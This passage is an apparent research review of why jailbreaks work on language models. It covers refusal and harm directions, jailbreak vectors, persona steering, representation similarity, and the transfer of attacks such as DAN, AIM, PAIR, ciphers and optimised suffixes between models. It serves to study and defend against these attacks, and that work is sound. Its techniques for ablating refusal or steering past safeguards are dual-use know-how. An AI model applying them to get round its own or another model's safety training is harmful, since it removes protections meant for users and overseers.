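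r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests, scaled to length 1

Suppose that activations contained only two numbers, and that the averages were (3, 1) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (2, 0), so r is (1, 0). To remove this direction from an activation h, researchers subtract the part of h that lies along r:

h without r = h − (h · r) r

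Removing the direction r from h changes the activation from (2.8, 4) to (0, 4). Researchers can also add a multiple of r to h. Arditi and colleagues found that removing the direction stopped models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. This is causal evidence because the researchers changed the activations without changing the prompt.

Chat models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the comparison could reflect either the recognition of harm or the decision to refuse. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by token position, taking a harm direction from the last token of the user's message and a refusal direction from the fixed tokens that the chat format adds after it. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B the two directions were most alike around layer 12 of 32 and least alike between about layers 20 and 28.

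Refusal may also involve more than one direction. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) cites Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found a group of directions that controls refusal better than a single one does.

### Evidence for a common mechanism

In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) collected 26 types of jailbreak and 352 harmful requests. For each type that worked well, they measured how the jailbreak changed the activation at the last token of the prompt, compared with the same request on its own. They averaged this change over 282 requests and called the result a jailbreak vector.

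They then took the vector from one type of jailbreak and subtracted it while the model was responding to successful prompts of other types. On four models that are easy to jailbreak, no more than 14% of the attacks still worked on average, whichever type the vector came from. Vectors from optimised suffixes stopped readable attacks too. However, the method also lowered Qwen 1.5 14B's score on a general knowledge test by 16 percentage points.

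Ball and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks work by making a request seem less harmful to the model. They built a harm direction and found that on most models, successful jailbreaks made the activation at the end of the prompt less aligned with it. To see whether this explained the effect of the vectors, they removed the harm direction from each vector and repeated the test:

| Model | Attacks still working: full vector | Vector without the harm direction | Random vector |
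|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 2% | 48% | 66% |
| Vicuna 7B | 2% | 40% | 57% |
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 0.1% | 30% | 61% |
| MPT 7B | 5% | 7% | 71% |

The random vectors show that almost any disturbance stops some jailbreaks. On the Vicuna and Qwen models, the jailbreak vectors lost much of their effect once the harm direction was removed, but they still did better than random ones. On MPT they kept almost all of their effect. Lower perceived harm therefore seems to be much of the mechanism on three of the models, but something else also contributes.

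The size of the drop in perceived harm also didn't predict how often an attack worked. The "Poems" strategy tended to cause one of the largest drops, but it worked on only 33% of requests to Vicuna 13B, while the AIM persona worked on 97%.

*JailbreakScope* (He, Wang and colleagues, USENIX Security 2026) looked for a common mechanism in individual parts of the model. The study tested seven attacks on five models and measured how strongly each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, favoured a refusing word such as "Sorry" over an agreeing word such as "Sure". In Llama 2 7B, one head contributed most to refusal and another to agreement.

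He and colleagues concluded that all seven attacks suppress the refusal head and strengthen the agreement head. Attacks that did this more strongly also made prompts look safer to a classifier reading the model's activations, with correlations between 0.64 and 0.79. But their figures for individual attacks are less uniform than this conclusion suggests. In the table, 1 is the refusal head's normal activity on a plain harmful request, or the agreement head's on a harmless one:

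| Attack | Llama 2 7B: refusal head | Llama 2 7B: agreement head | Vicuna 7B: refusal head | Vicuna 7B: agreement head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain harmful request) | 1.00 | −0.02 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| DeepInception (nested fiction) | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| PAIR (rewording) | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| GPTFuzz (automatically varied templates) | 0.28 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| CodeChameleon (request in altered form, with code to decode it) | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

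On Llama 2 7B, PAIR left the refusal head fully active and GPTFuzz barely strengthened the agreement head. On Vicuna 7B, GPTFuzz and CodeChameleon didn't suppress the refusal head at all. So the same attack can act differently even on two closely related models. Vicuna is a fine-tuned version of Llama, so all five models in the study belong to the Llama family, and the results can't show whether a pattern holds across model families.

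### Evidence that each attack works differently

In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained probes on five models to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes were small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt. The study used 10,800 prompts, made from 300 harmful requests, each in its plain form and combined with each of 35 attack methods.

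The probes were right about 70% to 89% of the time on new prompts from attack methods in their training data. Kirch and colleagues then left out each of the ten most successful methods in turn and tested the probes on the missing one. Average accuracy fell to between 41% and 79%, depending on the model and the type of probe, and was often worse than guessing. The researchers concluded that different jailbreaks exploit different features of a prompt.

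Poor accuracy on a new attack is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Suppose 30 of 300 prompts from a new attack succeed, and a probe gives those 30 the highest scores. If the probe's cut-off is so low that it labels 180 prompts as successes, its accuracy is only 50%, even though it ranked every success above every failure. A probe can also do well on familiar attacks by detecting which attack was used and predicting from that attack's success rate in the training data, which doesn't help with a new attack. Measuring AUROC within each held-out attack would avoid the cut-off problem.

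Another experiment by Kirch and colleagues suggests that the probes did learn something general. The researchers shifted the models' activations in the direction that a probe associated with jailbreak success, then sent harmful requests with no jailbreak. Average compliance rose from 21% to 41% with the most effective type of probe. Shifting the activations in the opposite direction lowered it to about 5%. The probes were trained on jailbreak prompts, so whatever they detected also affects refusal when there is no jailbreak.

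Kumar and Ahuja went further and looked for a separate explanation of each successful prompt. Their method, LOCA, starts with a request that the model refuses and a jailbreak of the same request that works. It uses features like those in Anthropic's study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, each represented by a direction v. LOCA picks one token and one feature in the jailbreak prompt and resets that feature to its level in the refused request:

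new activation = jailbreak activation + (level in refused request − level in jailbreak) × v

The method chooses the change predicted to bring the model's next-word probabilities closest to those for the refused request, then recalculates before choosing the next one. On Llama 3.1 8B, six to eight changes in an early layer were enough on average to restore refusal. Three other models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, needed about nine to twelve, mostly in later layers. Two earlier methods usually failed even with 20 changes. Kumar and Ahuja mainly counted a refusal as restored if the first word matched the original refusal. This test can be wrong when a jailbreak makes the model refuse first and then comply.

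In one case, a prompt told Llama it was in a privileged "Developer Mode". Two changes in layer 11 restored refusal. One strengthened a feature that responds to many kinds of harmful requests, and the other weakened a feature that responds to harmless requests for code. The first change could apply to almost any jailbreak, while the second seems specific to the software setting of this one.

LOCA also worked about as well when the researchers paired tokens from the two prompts at random. This suggests that many of the changes restore a general signal of harm spread across the refused request. Kumar and Ahuja don't compare the features behind different families of attack, so their results show that each prompt has a short explanation, but not that the explanations differ between personas and ciphers.

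### Different routes to the same step

The two sets of findings are compatible if attacks start differently but end by weakening the same signal. Suppose an attack changes three numbers in a model: the strength of the refusal signal, how far the model has taken on a character, and how far it is treating the prompt as a puzzle. A persona changes them by (−1, 1, 0) and a cipher by (−1, 0, 1). The cosine similarity of these two vectors is 0.5, on a scale where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones.

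Subtracting the persona's vector from the cipher attack gives (0, −1, 1), which restores the refusal signal. This stops the cipher attack even though the two attacks share only their last step. A probe trained to detect characters would still miss the cipher.

The jailbreak vectors that Ball and colleagues measured had average similarities of 0.49 to 0.66, much like those in the example. Removing the common part in the example would reduce the similarity to zero, but removing the harm direction from the real vectors reduced it only slightly, so the real attacks must have something else in common. It could be another part of the refusal mechanism or a side effect of surrounding a request with extra instructions. They found that vectors for an Italian translation and for happiness were much less similar. Neither involves such instructions, so a long jailbreak that fails would be a better control.

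Chua and colleagues provide more direct evidence of different routes. They measured the harm and refusal directions separately in successful attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, at a late layer where the two are easy to tell apart:

| Attack | Harm direction | Refusal direction |
|---|---|---|
| DAN (persona) | Active | Suppressed |
| PAIR (rewording) | Suppressed | Active |
| CodeAttack (request hidden in program code) | Suppressed | Suppressed |

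Under the persona, the model still represented the request as harmful but not as something to refuse, as we would expect from competing objectives. With CodeAttack, it represented the request as neither, which fits mismatched generalisation. PAIR is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was strongly active at the end of the prompt. He et al. found something similar on Llama 2 7B, where PAIR did not affect the refusal head.

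DAN and PAIR had opposite effects on the two directions, even though both use readable language and Angell grouped PAIR with the persona attacks. The division between semantic and encoding attacks therefore doesn't match a simple division between internal mechanisms.

The result for DAN also seems to contradict Ball and colleagues, who found that persona attacks lowered perceived harm. This is probably because they worked mostly in the middle layers, where the harm and refusal directions can be hard to separate, so a persona that suppressed only refusal could appear to lower perceived harm. The two teams also used different models, so confirming this explanation would require repeating both measurements on the same model.

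Different attacks may also depend on the same mechanism after they get past refusal. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for weights that help a model write harmful answers but matter little for ordinary tasks. When they set about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all weights to zero, or roughly 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion, harmful answers became much less common under a range of jailbreaks. Weights identified from one type of harm, such as malware, also mattered for others, such as hate speech.

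Some of this effect came from the altered models becoming more cautious and refusing more often. But when the researchers also disabled refusal, the models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. So attacks that get past refusal in different ways can still rely on the same small set of weights to produce the answer.

### What the studies show about encodings

Most of this evidence comes from attacks in readable language. Few of the studies report separate results for encodings, and some of the attacks they include are only loosely encodings:

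| Study | Encoding attacks | Result for them |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Left out base64 and ROT13, but included split-up requests and automatic obfuscation | Vectors from these two attacks stopped other jailbreaks on the models where they worked |
| He and colleagues | CodeChameleon | Suppressed the refusal head on Llama 2 7B but not on Vicuna 7B |
| Kirch and colleagues | Base64, ROT13, dropped vowels and letters replaced by similar symbols | No separate result |
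| Kumar and Ahuja | Any that succeeded in the collection by Kirch and colleagues | No separate result |
| Chua and colleagues | CodeAttack | Suppressed both the harm and refusal directions |
| Orgad and colleagues | None among the main attacks, which began the answer for the model, disabled its refusals or did both | No result from the main tests |

Base64 and ROT13 worked too rarely to be among the ten most successful methods on any of the five models studied by Kirch and colleagues, so their test on held-out attacks can't show whether a probe trained on personas would fail on ciphers. LOCA also requires successful attacks, so it will have had few examples of these two ciphers. Most of the models in both studies were small and may not have been able to read them.

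Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, avoided this problem by using an encoding that their four models could read. They replaced letters with near-identical characters from other alphabets and put the result in a template that told the model the text was encoded. They did this to 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects, and counted refusals:

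| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

Llama refused encoded requests whether or not they were harmful, so its high refusal rate isn't evidence that it recognised the harm. The format of the prompt seems to have triggered the refusals. Qwen still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones most of the time. When a different encoding, bold mathematical letters, was used, Llama refused 59% of harmful requests and 41% of harmless ones, so the effect depends on both the model and the encoding.

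Zhang and colleagues also tested the template with ordinary text inside it. The template was the main cause of the loss of discrimination on two of the four models, and the unusual characters were the main cause on a third. The researchers tried to explain this pattern from the models' activations but withdrew that analysis, so the internal cause is unknown.

### Personas as internal features

For persona attacks, there is more direct evidence of what changes inside the model. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B to play 275 characters and averaged each model's activations for each character. In all three models, these averages differed most along a direction that ran from fantastical characters, such as ghosts and bards, to professional ones, such as reviewers and consultants. Each model's ordinary assistant character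 was close to the professional end.

Lu and colleagues defined the assistant axis as the model's average activation when acting as the ordinary assistant minus its average when playing other characters. They tested it on 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question. Without intervention, these attacks got harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the questions alone. Pushing the activations towards the assistant end of the axis made harmful answers much less common.

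After this change, the models mostly still engaged with the question instead of refusing, but steered towards a harmless answer. A persona attack may therefore work partly by changing which character answers, and restoring the assistant character can prevent harmful answers without restoring refusal.

The researchers also tried a gentler intervention that acts only when a model moves too far from the assistant. For an activation h, an axis v of length 1 and a minimum level τ, they used:

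new h = h − v × min(h · v − τ, 0)

If the minimum is 5, the formula raises an activation whose level along the axis is 2 to 5, but leaves one at 7 unchanged. Applying the formula to several layers of Qwen and Llama reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the models' scores on four tests of ability.

Distance from the assistant explains only part of the effect. The angel and demon personas were about equally far from it, but playing the demon led to more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested only persona attacks. Applying the same limit to cipher prompts that a model can read would show whether ciphers work without moving the model away from its assistant character.

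Several of these structures appear in more than one model family. Chua and colleagues found separate harm and refusal directions in five families. In the study of personas, the characters' positions along the main direction correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. The base version of Gemma had almost the same direction, so it may come largely from pretraining, and different developers pretrain on overlapping text.

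The similarity is weaker beyond the main direction. Along the second most important direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. If personas work by moving models along these directions, personas that rely on the main one should transfer between all three models, but personas that rely on the second should transfer less well to Gemma. Lu and colleagues didn't test whether individual persona prompts follow this pattern.

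## Do shared representations cause attacks to transfer?

Lu and colleagues found that models from three developers internally arrange 275 characters in much the same order. Some researchers think neural networks generally tend to agree in this way, and Angell et al. use this idea to explain transfer. They argue that if two models represent ordinary text similarly, a prompt that exploits one model's representations should often work on the other too.

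### The platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks grow larger and learn from more data, they come to represent the world in the same way, even if some learn from text and others from images. They called this the platonic representation hypothesis. In their main experiment, they gave 1,024 images to vision models and the images' captions to language models, then checked whether both kinds of model placed the same items close together. The overlap was larger for more capable language models.

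Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some measures of similarity give larger models higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Scores from measures that compare the overall arrangement of points rise by chance as representations gain dimensions. Extra layers also raise the score, because researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. They corrected for both effects by shuffling the items so that images and captions no longer matched, recalculating the score many times, and counting only similarity above the level that shuffling produced.

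Gröger and colleagues applied the correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models. The correlation with the language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for one common measure of overall arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for shared neighbours. The models agreed on which items were neighbours but not on how far apart they were. They therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, in which models converge on neighbours alone. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure also differ in what they compare, so the contrast may not simply be between local and overall structure.

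Even agreement on neighbours may be crude. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) note that a photograph's ten nearest neighbours in a collection of 1,024 images may be barely related to it, because the collection contains nothing closer. When they searched 15 million items, a vision model and a language model shared only 0.8% of their ten nearest neighbours, down from 13.5%. Agreement held steady only when they enlarged the neighbourhood in proportion, to 1% of the collection. They concluded that the two kinds of model agree on broad categories but organise the details differently. They also cite 2025 research which found that agreement depends on how much information the two kinds of data share.

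Other critics question what the agreement means. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) places shared neighbours near the bottom of a hierarchy of criteria for two models having the same representation. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers have no consensus on what the models are converging to.

Most of this dispute is about whether images and text lead to the same representations. The evidence for shared representations is much stronger when both models read text. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families detailed captions of images, and compared how each model arranged the captions within a category. The correlations between models were 0.94 to 0.98. Angell and co-authors' explanation for transfer requires only that language models have similar representations of text, so it could be right even if the platonic hypothesis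 is wrong about images.

### Measuring the similarity of two models

In the February 2026 talk, Angell described how the team compared models. They gave each one 10,000 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions, and recorded the representation of the last token. They took it from a layer the same fraction of the way through each model, so that they could compare models with different numbers of layers. For each prompt, they found the 100 prompts with the closest representations and drew a link to each. The similarity of two models is then:

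similarity = links found in both models / links found in at least one of them

Suppose we use only three neighbours. For a question about bread, one model's neighbours are questions about cakes, pizza and pasta, and another model's are questions about cakes, pizza and ovens. The models share two of the four distinct neighbours, so their similarity on this prompt is 0.5.

With 100 neighbours per prompt, two models that share s of them on average have a similarity of s / (200 − s):

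| Similarity | Neighbours shared, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.005 (chance) | 1 |
| 0.28 | 44 |
| 0.42 | 59 |
| 0.50 | 67 |

Gröger and colleagues prove that, for unrelated representations, the expected share of common neighbours is k / (n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours and n the number of prompts. Here the chance level is 100 / 9,999, or about 1%. A similarity of 0.28 is far above that, and few pairs in the study scored above 0.5.

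An audience member asked why the team hadn't used CKA, the measure whose correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.45 in the study of images and captions. Angell replied that CKA and the team's measure, which counts shared neighbours, were very similar and that neither was better. The choice probably matters more than Angell suggested, because the models' representations differed greatly in length, and CKA's chance score grows with length while the chance score for shared neighbours doesn't. Comparing one layer per model also avoids the inflation that comes from searching for the best match. The researchers tried several layers, though, and if they chose the one that best predicted transfer, that would have made the correlation look slightly stronger.

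A more serious limitation is the use of 100 neighbours out of 10,000, or 1%. Koepke and colleagues found that at this proportion, agreement survives even when models differ on details. The 100 nearest neighbours of a question about bread might include most of the cookery questions in the collection. The score therefore mainly measures whether two models sort prompts into similar topics. It is weaker evidence of whether they draw the same finer distinctions, such as between a question asked directly and the same question asked inside a story. A persona attack may depend on those distinctions.

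### Do attacks transfer better between similar models?

Angell et al. compared these similarity scores with the results of their 10,329 jailbreak prompts. For each pair of models, they used AUROC to measure how well a prompt's attack strength on one model predicted its success on the other, then averaged the scores for the two directions.

Angell described the result as a loose correlation. No pair of highly similar models had poor transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had good transfer. We would expect this if similarity helps attacks transfer but other things can too. The pattern may also be partly an effect of measuring transfer with AUROC, which can be high for two dissimilar models merely because both are more vulnerable to personas than to ciphers.

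The study has less data than the number of prompts suggests. Twenty models form 380 ordered pairs, but both measures are the same in each direction, so there are only 190 distinct pairs. These pairs aren't independent. Each model appears in 19 of them, so one unusual model affects a tenth of the points on the graph.

The models also come from only three families, with seven versions of Llama, seven of Gemma and six of Qwen. There are 57 pairs within a family and 133 across families. Pairs within a family tended to be more similar, which Angell attributed to shared training data and to developers training some models on the answers of others. Either practice could also make attacks transfer for reasons other than similar representations. A correlation among the 133 cross-family pairs alone would be better evidence for the shared-representation explanation, because it couldn't come from differences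 between within-family and cross-family pairs.

The correlation was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters, which Angell considered consistent with the platonic hypothesis. But only six of the 20 models are that large. They form 15 pairs, three of which compare versions of the same 70-billion-parameter Llama. With so few pairs, a tight correlation can easily arise by chance. Noise could also explain the difference more simply, because small models fail on many prompts they can't follow, which makes the measure of transfer noisier for them than for larger models.

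### Making one model more similar to another

Angell acknowledged that similarity might only be a proxy for whatever makes attacks transfer. To test this, the researchers made pairs of models more similar and checked whether transfer improved. They used benign distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model's answers to harmless prompts.

The teacher answered about 52,000 Alpaca instructions, and the researchers trained the student to reproduce its answers. Such fine-tuning usually weakens a model's safeguards, even when the data are harmless, so the researchers added 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests, generated before the training. Angell said that without these the student stopped refusing altogether. The teacher never received a harmful request, so the student couldn't copy its response to one.

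They used three pairs of models, each from two different families:

| Teacher | Student | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 2.5 14B | Rose from 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Rose by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Rose by 0.10 to 0.12 |

The researchers then measured transfer from the student to the teacher. With the fixed set of 10,329 prompts, the transfer rate rose in all three pairs and at every strength threshold, particularly at the higher ones. Angell called the gains "a little bit marginal", though they were bigger for the largest pair.

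The researchers also optimised new suffixes against the student, once before distillation and once after. Suffixes found on the distilled student transferred better to the teacher. The improvement was slight for the smallest pair but around 50% or more for the larger ones. They used the best checkpoint from each training run, which would exaggerate the effect if they chose it for its transfer rate.

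These results come from only three pairs, each trained for one pass through the data with one configuration. The student was always smaller than the teacher, but pairs with larger students also had larger teachers, so it is unclear whether the larger effect in the largest pair came from the student's size, the teacher's size or the model families. Angell thought the student's size probably mattered more.

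The timing fits the explanation only loosely. Similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, but the transfer rate didn't follow the same curve. The researchers suggest this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas transfer depends on the whole model. That may be right, but the mismatch would also appear if something else the student learned caused the improvement.

Distillation between two Llama models barely changed their similarity, probably because they already had so much in common. This pair could serve as a control. If attacks also transferred better between the two models after distillation, the improvement couldn't be due to greater similarity, at least as measured in the study.

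In an earlier version of their abstract, Angell et al. wrote that raising similarity "causally increases" transfer, but they changed this to "systematically increases" in the conference version. The later wording is easier to defend. The experiment shows that distillation improved transfer, but distillation changes much more about a model than which prompts it represents similarly.

### What does a higher transfer rate mean here?

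The teacher doesn't change during the experiment, so each fixed prompt is as effective against it after distillation as before. The transfer rate can therefore rise only if a different selection of prompts is strong against the student. This rules out the explanation that the target became easier to attack. Two explanations remain, that the student acquired weaknesses the teacher has or that it lost weaknesses the teacher doesn't have.

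Before distillation, the AIM persona jailbreak worked very well on Qwen 2.5 7B but not on its teacher, Llama 3.1 8B. After learning from Llama's harmless answers, Qwen resisted AIM much better.

Suppose 1,000 prompts are strong on the student before distillation. Of these, 300 use a persona that never works on the teacher, and the other 700 have an average success of 0.5 on the teacher. The transfer rate is 350 / 1,000, or 35%. If distillation makes the student resist the persona and changes nothing else, only the 700 prompts still count as strong, and the rate rises to 350 / 700, or 50%. Attacks now seem to transfer much better, although no prompt has become more effective on either model.

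This still supports the idea that similar models respond to attacks in similar ways. It doesn't show that the student inherited the teacher's vulnerabilities, which is how the researchers describe the result. To check that, they could count the prompts that worked on the teacher all along but became strong on the student only after distillation. The suffix test is better evidence of shared vulnerabilities, because the researchers found new suffixes on each version of the student, and those from the distilled version worked better against the unchanged teacher.

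AIM was the only attack for which Angell showed this effect, and it is an extreme case. The result also has another possible explanation. The training data included 5,120 refusals, about 9% of the total. Although the student had written them itself, training on them may have made it more resistant to AIM regardless of the teacher. When an audience member asked whether the resistance came from Llama or was a side effect of fine-tuning, Angell said that the team didn't have enough evidence to tell.

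Some of the rise in transfer could also occur because the student becomes harder to jailbreak in general. Fewer prompts would then reach the strength threshold, and those that did would probably be strong against most models, so transfer would improve to unrelated models as well as to the teacher. If similarity is responsible, transfer from the distilled student should improve most to the teacher and the models most like it. The researchers could check this without testing any of the 20 models again, because they already have every model's responses to the same prompts.

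### Similar representations, different behaviour

Another audience member raised the more basic objection that two models can represent harmless prompts similarly without having the same weaknesses. A Llama model just before its refusal training and the same model just after it would represent harmless prompts in almost the same way, but only the later version would refuse harmful requests.

Angell replied that comparing models on harmless prompts is a weaker test of similarity than comparing them on harmful ones, so finding a correlation anyway is a stronger result. Angell agreed that someone could construct a counterexample and said that was why the team had used so many prompts and sampled ten responses to each.

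The reply answers a different objection, that two models might look alike only because they refuse the same prompts. A larger sample doesn't remove the counterexample either. It makes the estimate for these 20 models more precise, but all 20 had been through safety training, so the study can't show how well similarity predicts transfer when safety training differs greatly.

The counterexample also shows why the direction of transfer matters. Nearly every attack that works on the version with refusal training would work on the earlier version, which would usually answer the plain request anyway. Most attacks that work on the earlier version would fail on the one with refusal training. A symmetric measure of similarity can't predict this difference.

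Nor do two models need similar representations in order to share a weakness. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* proves for a simple case that two networks can give the same output for every input while representing the inputs differently. It is easy to see how with a small example. Suppose that a network represents three inputs as (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 2) and adds the two numbers to get its output, which gives 0, 1 and 2. Another network stores the first number multiplied by ten, then divides it by ten before adding:

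| Input | Network A stores | Network B stores | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Second | (1, 0) | (10, 0) | 1 |
| Third | (0, 2) | (0, 2) | 2 |

The first input's nearest neighbour is the second input in network A but the third in network B. Yet any change to the input has the same effect on both networks, so every attack would transfer perfectly. Real models are much more complicated, but Koepke and colleagues cite two studies from 2025 in which networks behaved alike although their representations didn't match.

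*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* and its conference version, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, use the proof to support a competing explanation. They propose that attacks on the input transfer readily because models share the same input space, and that only attacks that act directly on a model's internal activations need similar representations to transfer. Personas and ciphers are both attacks on the input, since the attacker supplies ordinary text. If this explanation is right, they could transfer between models whose representations aren't very similar, which would help explain why attacks transfer well between some dissimilar pairs. It wouldn't explain why personas transfer better than ciphers, because both are text.

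### Does similarity explain the gap between personas and ciphers?

The study gives each pair of models a single similarity score, which is the same for persona and cipher attacks. The score can help predict which models an attack will transfer between, but it can't explain why one kind of attack transfers better than another between the same two models. To explain that, Angell et al. must also assume that natural-language attacks exploit the part of the representation that models share, while ciphers exploit quirks of individual models.

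The researchers could test the assumption by measuring similarity on harmless prompts in cipher. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* notes that similarity depends on the inputs as well as the models, so two models that agree closely on plain English might not agree on base64. If the assumption is right, models should generally be less similar on enciphered prompts, and pairs with unusually high similarity on them should share more cipher attacks. But a low score could just mean that one model can't decode the cipher, so the test should include only models that can.

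The distillation experiment doesn't settle the question, because its main results combine all 33 strategies. The researchers analysed only AIM and optimised suffixes separately, and the suffix results fit poorly with their explanation of the gap. Angell said that suffixes, like ciphers, generally transferred less well than personas. Suffixes are usually meaningless to a reader, so they ought to depend on quirks of individual models. Yet they transferred better once the models had become more similar. The effect of distillation evidently isn't limited to attacks in natural language, and it might extend to ciphers too.

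The results for the fixed prompts could show whether it does, if the researchers separated them by attack family and calculated:

effect on the gap = (persona transfer after − before) − (cipher transfer after − before)

Suppose that persona transfer rises from 40% to 52%. If cipher transfer rises from 10% to 22%, the gap between them doesn't change, and similarity explains transfer in general but not the difference between the two kinds of attack. If cipher transfer stays at 10%, the gap widens by 12 percentage points, as we would expect from the researchers' account of ciphers.

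Angell also doubted that all jailbreaks work the same way. Angell said that suffixes seem to suppress the refusal direction, while personas seem to create a conflict between the model's goals of being helpful and being harmless. If there are several mechanisms, similar representations might matter a lot for some attacks and very little for others.

### Rival explanations

Shared training data could both make models similar and make attacks transfer. Developers collect much of their pretraining text from the same websites, and Koepke and colleagues expect this overlap to produce broad agreement on categories. *Reality and Practice* goes further and argues that, according to the platonic hypothesis's own mathematics, models converge on a statistic of how often things occur together in the training data.

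Common pretraining data may be an earlier step in the shared-representation explanation rather than a rival to it, if common data produce similar representations and these make attacks transfer. But common data could also have a direct effect. For example, two models trained on the same role-play forums may both have learned to stay in character, even if they represent other text differently. The distillation experiment shows that common pretraining data can't be the whole explanation, since transfer improved with no change to either model's pretraining, but it doesn't show how much of the original correlation is due to common data.

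The small models that Chang and colleagues trained are evidence that training data alone doesn't determine which attacks transfer. Even with identical data, the pairings of template and request that worked differed much more between models from separate pretraining runs than between models from a single run. Something that varies by chance between runs must therefore affect which prompts transfer. Representations could be responsible, but the researchers would have to measure how similar they are to find out.

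Similar safety training could also explain transfer. If several developers use the same public safety data, or leave out the same kind of request, their models will have the same gaps. Distillation partly controls for this, because the student trained on its own refusals, not the teacher's. However, the teacher may have refused a few of the 52,000 supposedly harmless instructions or added warnings to its answers, and the student would have learned to do the same.

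Models may also share weaknesses because one was trained on another's output or because both come from the same base model. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that a base model's representations can predict with about 75% accuracy which jailbreaks will work on models fine-tuned from it. But related models have so much else in common that this result doesn't isolate the effect of representations.

The distillation experiment has the same weakness, since it trains the student to imitate the teacher. The student may pick up the teacher's style, its typical opening words and its tendency to follow odd instructions, any of which could affect a jailbreak. Angell compared the result to subliminal learning, in which a model also acquires a trait that is never mentioned in its training data. For example, researchers instruct a model to prefer owls and have it write lists of numbers, and a second model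 trained on those numbers develops the same preference for owls. Changes in representation might be how the trait is acquired, or they might be a side effect of learning to behave like the teacher.

Someone else at the talk suggested that personas might work better on models that are more helpful in general. Training on 52,000 answers could well make a student more willing to follow instructions. By itself, this would probably lower the transfer rate for the fixed prompts, because more prompts would pass the strength threshold on the student, including weaker ones that fail on the teacher. General helpfulness better explains the original correlation, since two models that follow instructions equally readily may be vulnerable to the same personas.

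### How to separate the explanations

Researchers could separate most of these explanations by training several copies of one student. All the copies would train on the same harmless instructions and the same refusals, and would differ only in whose answers they learned from and what happened to their representations:

| Training | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The student's own answers | The effect of extra training and practice at refusing |
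| Teacher A's answers | The effect that Angell et al. measured |
| Teacher B's answers | Whether it matters which model the student imitates |
| The student's own answers, with representations pushed towards A's | The effect of similarity with little imitation |
| Teacher A's answers, with representations kept as they were | The effect of imitation with little added similarity |

Representations and answers are hard to change separately in a real model, so the last two copies would only approximate this. They would still distinguish the explanations better than ordinary distillation does. If shared representations cause transfer, attacks found on the fourth copy should transfer to teacher A better than those found on the first, and attacks found on the fifth should transfer only slightly better, if at all. If imitation is the cause, attacks from the fifth copy should show the improvement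 and attacks from the fourth shouldn't. If extra training or practice at refusing is enough, even attacks from the first copy should transfer better than attacks from the original student, with similar gains on A and B.

To separate the effects of pretraining data from those of safety training, researchers would need to train small models from scratch, as Chang and colleagues did. They could combine two non-overlapping collections of pretraining text with two sets of safety data and train several models on each of the four combinations. Some pairs of models would share only their pretraining text, some only their safety data, some both and some neither. If pairs that share only safety data have dissimilar representations but the same weaknesses, safety training is the better explanation for transfer. The models would have to be large enough to decode at least one cipher, so that researchers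 could compare ciphers with personas in every kind of pair.

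## What do optimised suffixes and image attacks show about the explanation?

Optimised suffixes and images altered by automated search contain no persona, story or argument, and they don't disguise the request, so they are a useful test of the shared-representation explanation. If attacks transfer because models represent meaning in similar ways, attacks with no readable meaning should transfer poorly, but in 2023 they seemed to transfer well.

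### Suffixes that worked on commercial models

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, used an automated search to find short strings that made small open-weight models likely to begin their answers by agreeing. They searched on two sizes of a model called Vicuna, using 25 harmful requests, and in another run added two sizes of a model called Guanaco. They then tried the strings on commercial models with 388 other requests:

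| Target | No suffix | Better of two Vicuna suffixes | Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | At least one of four suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
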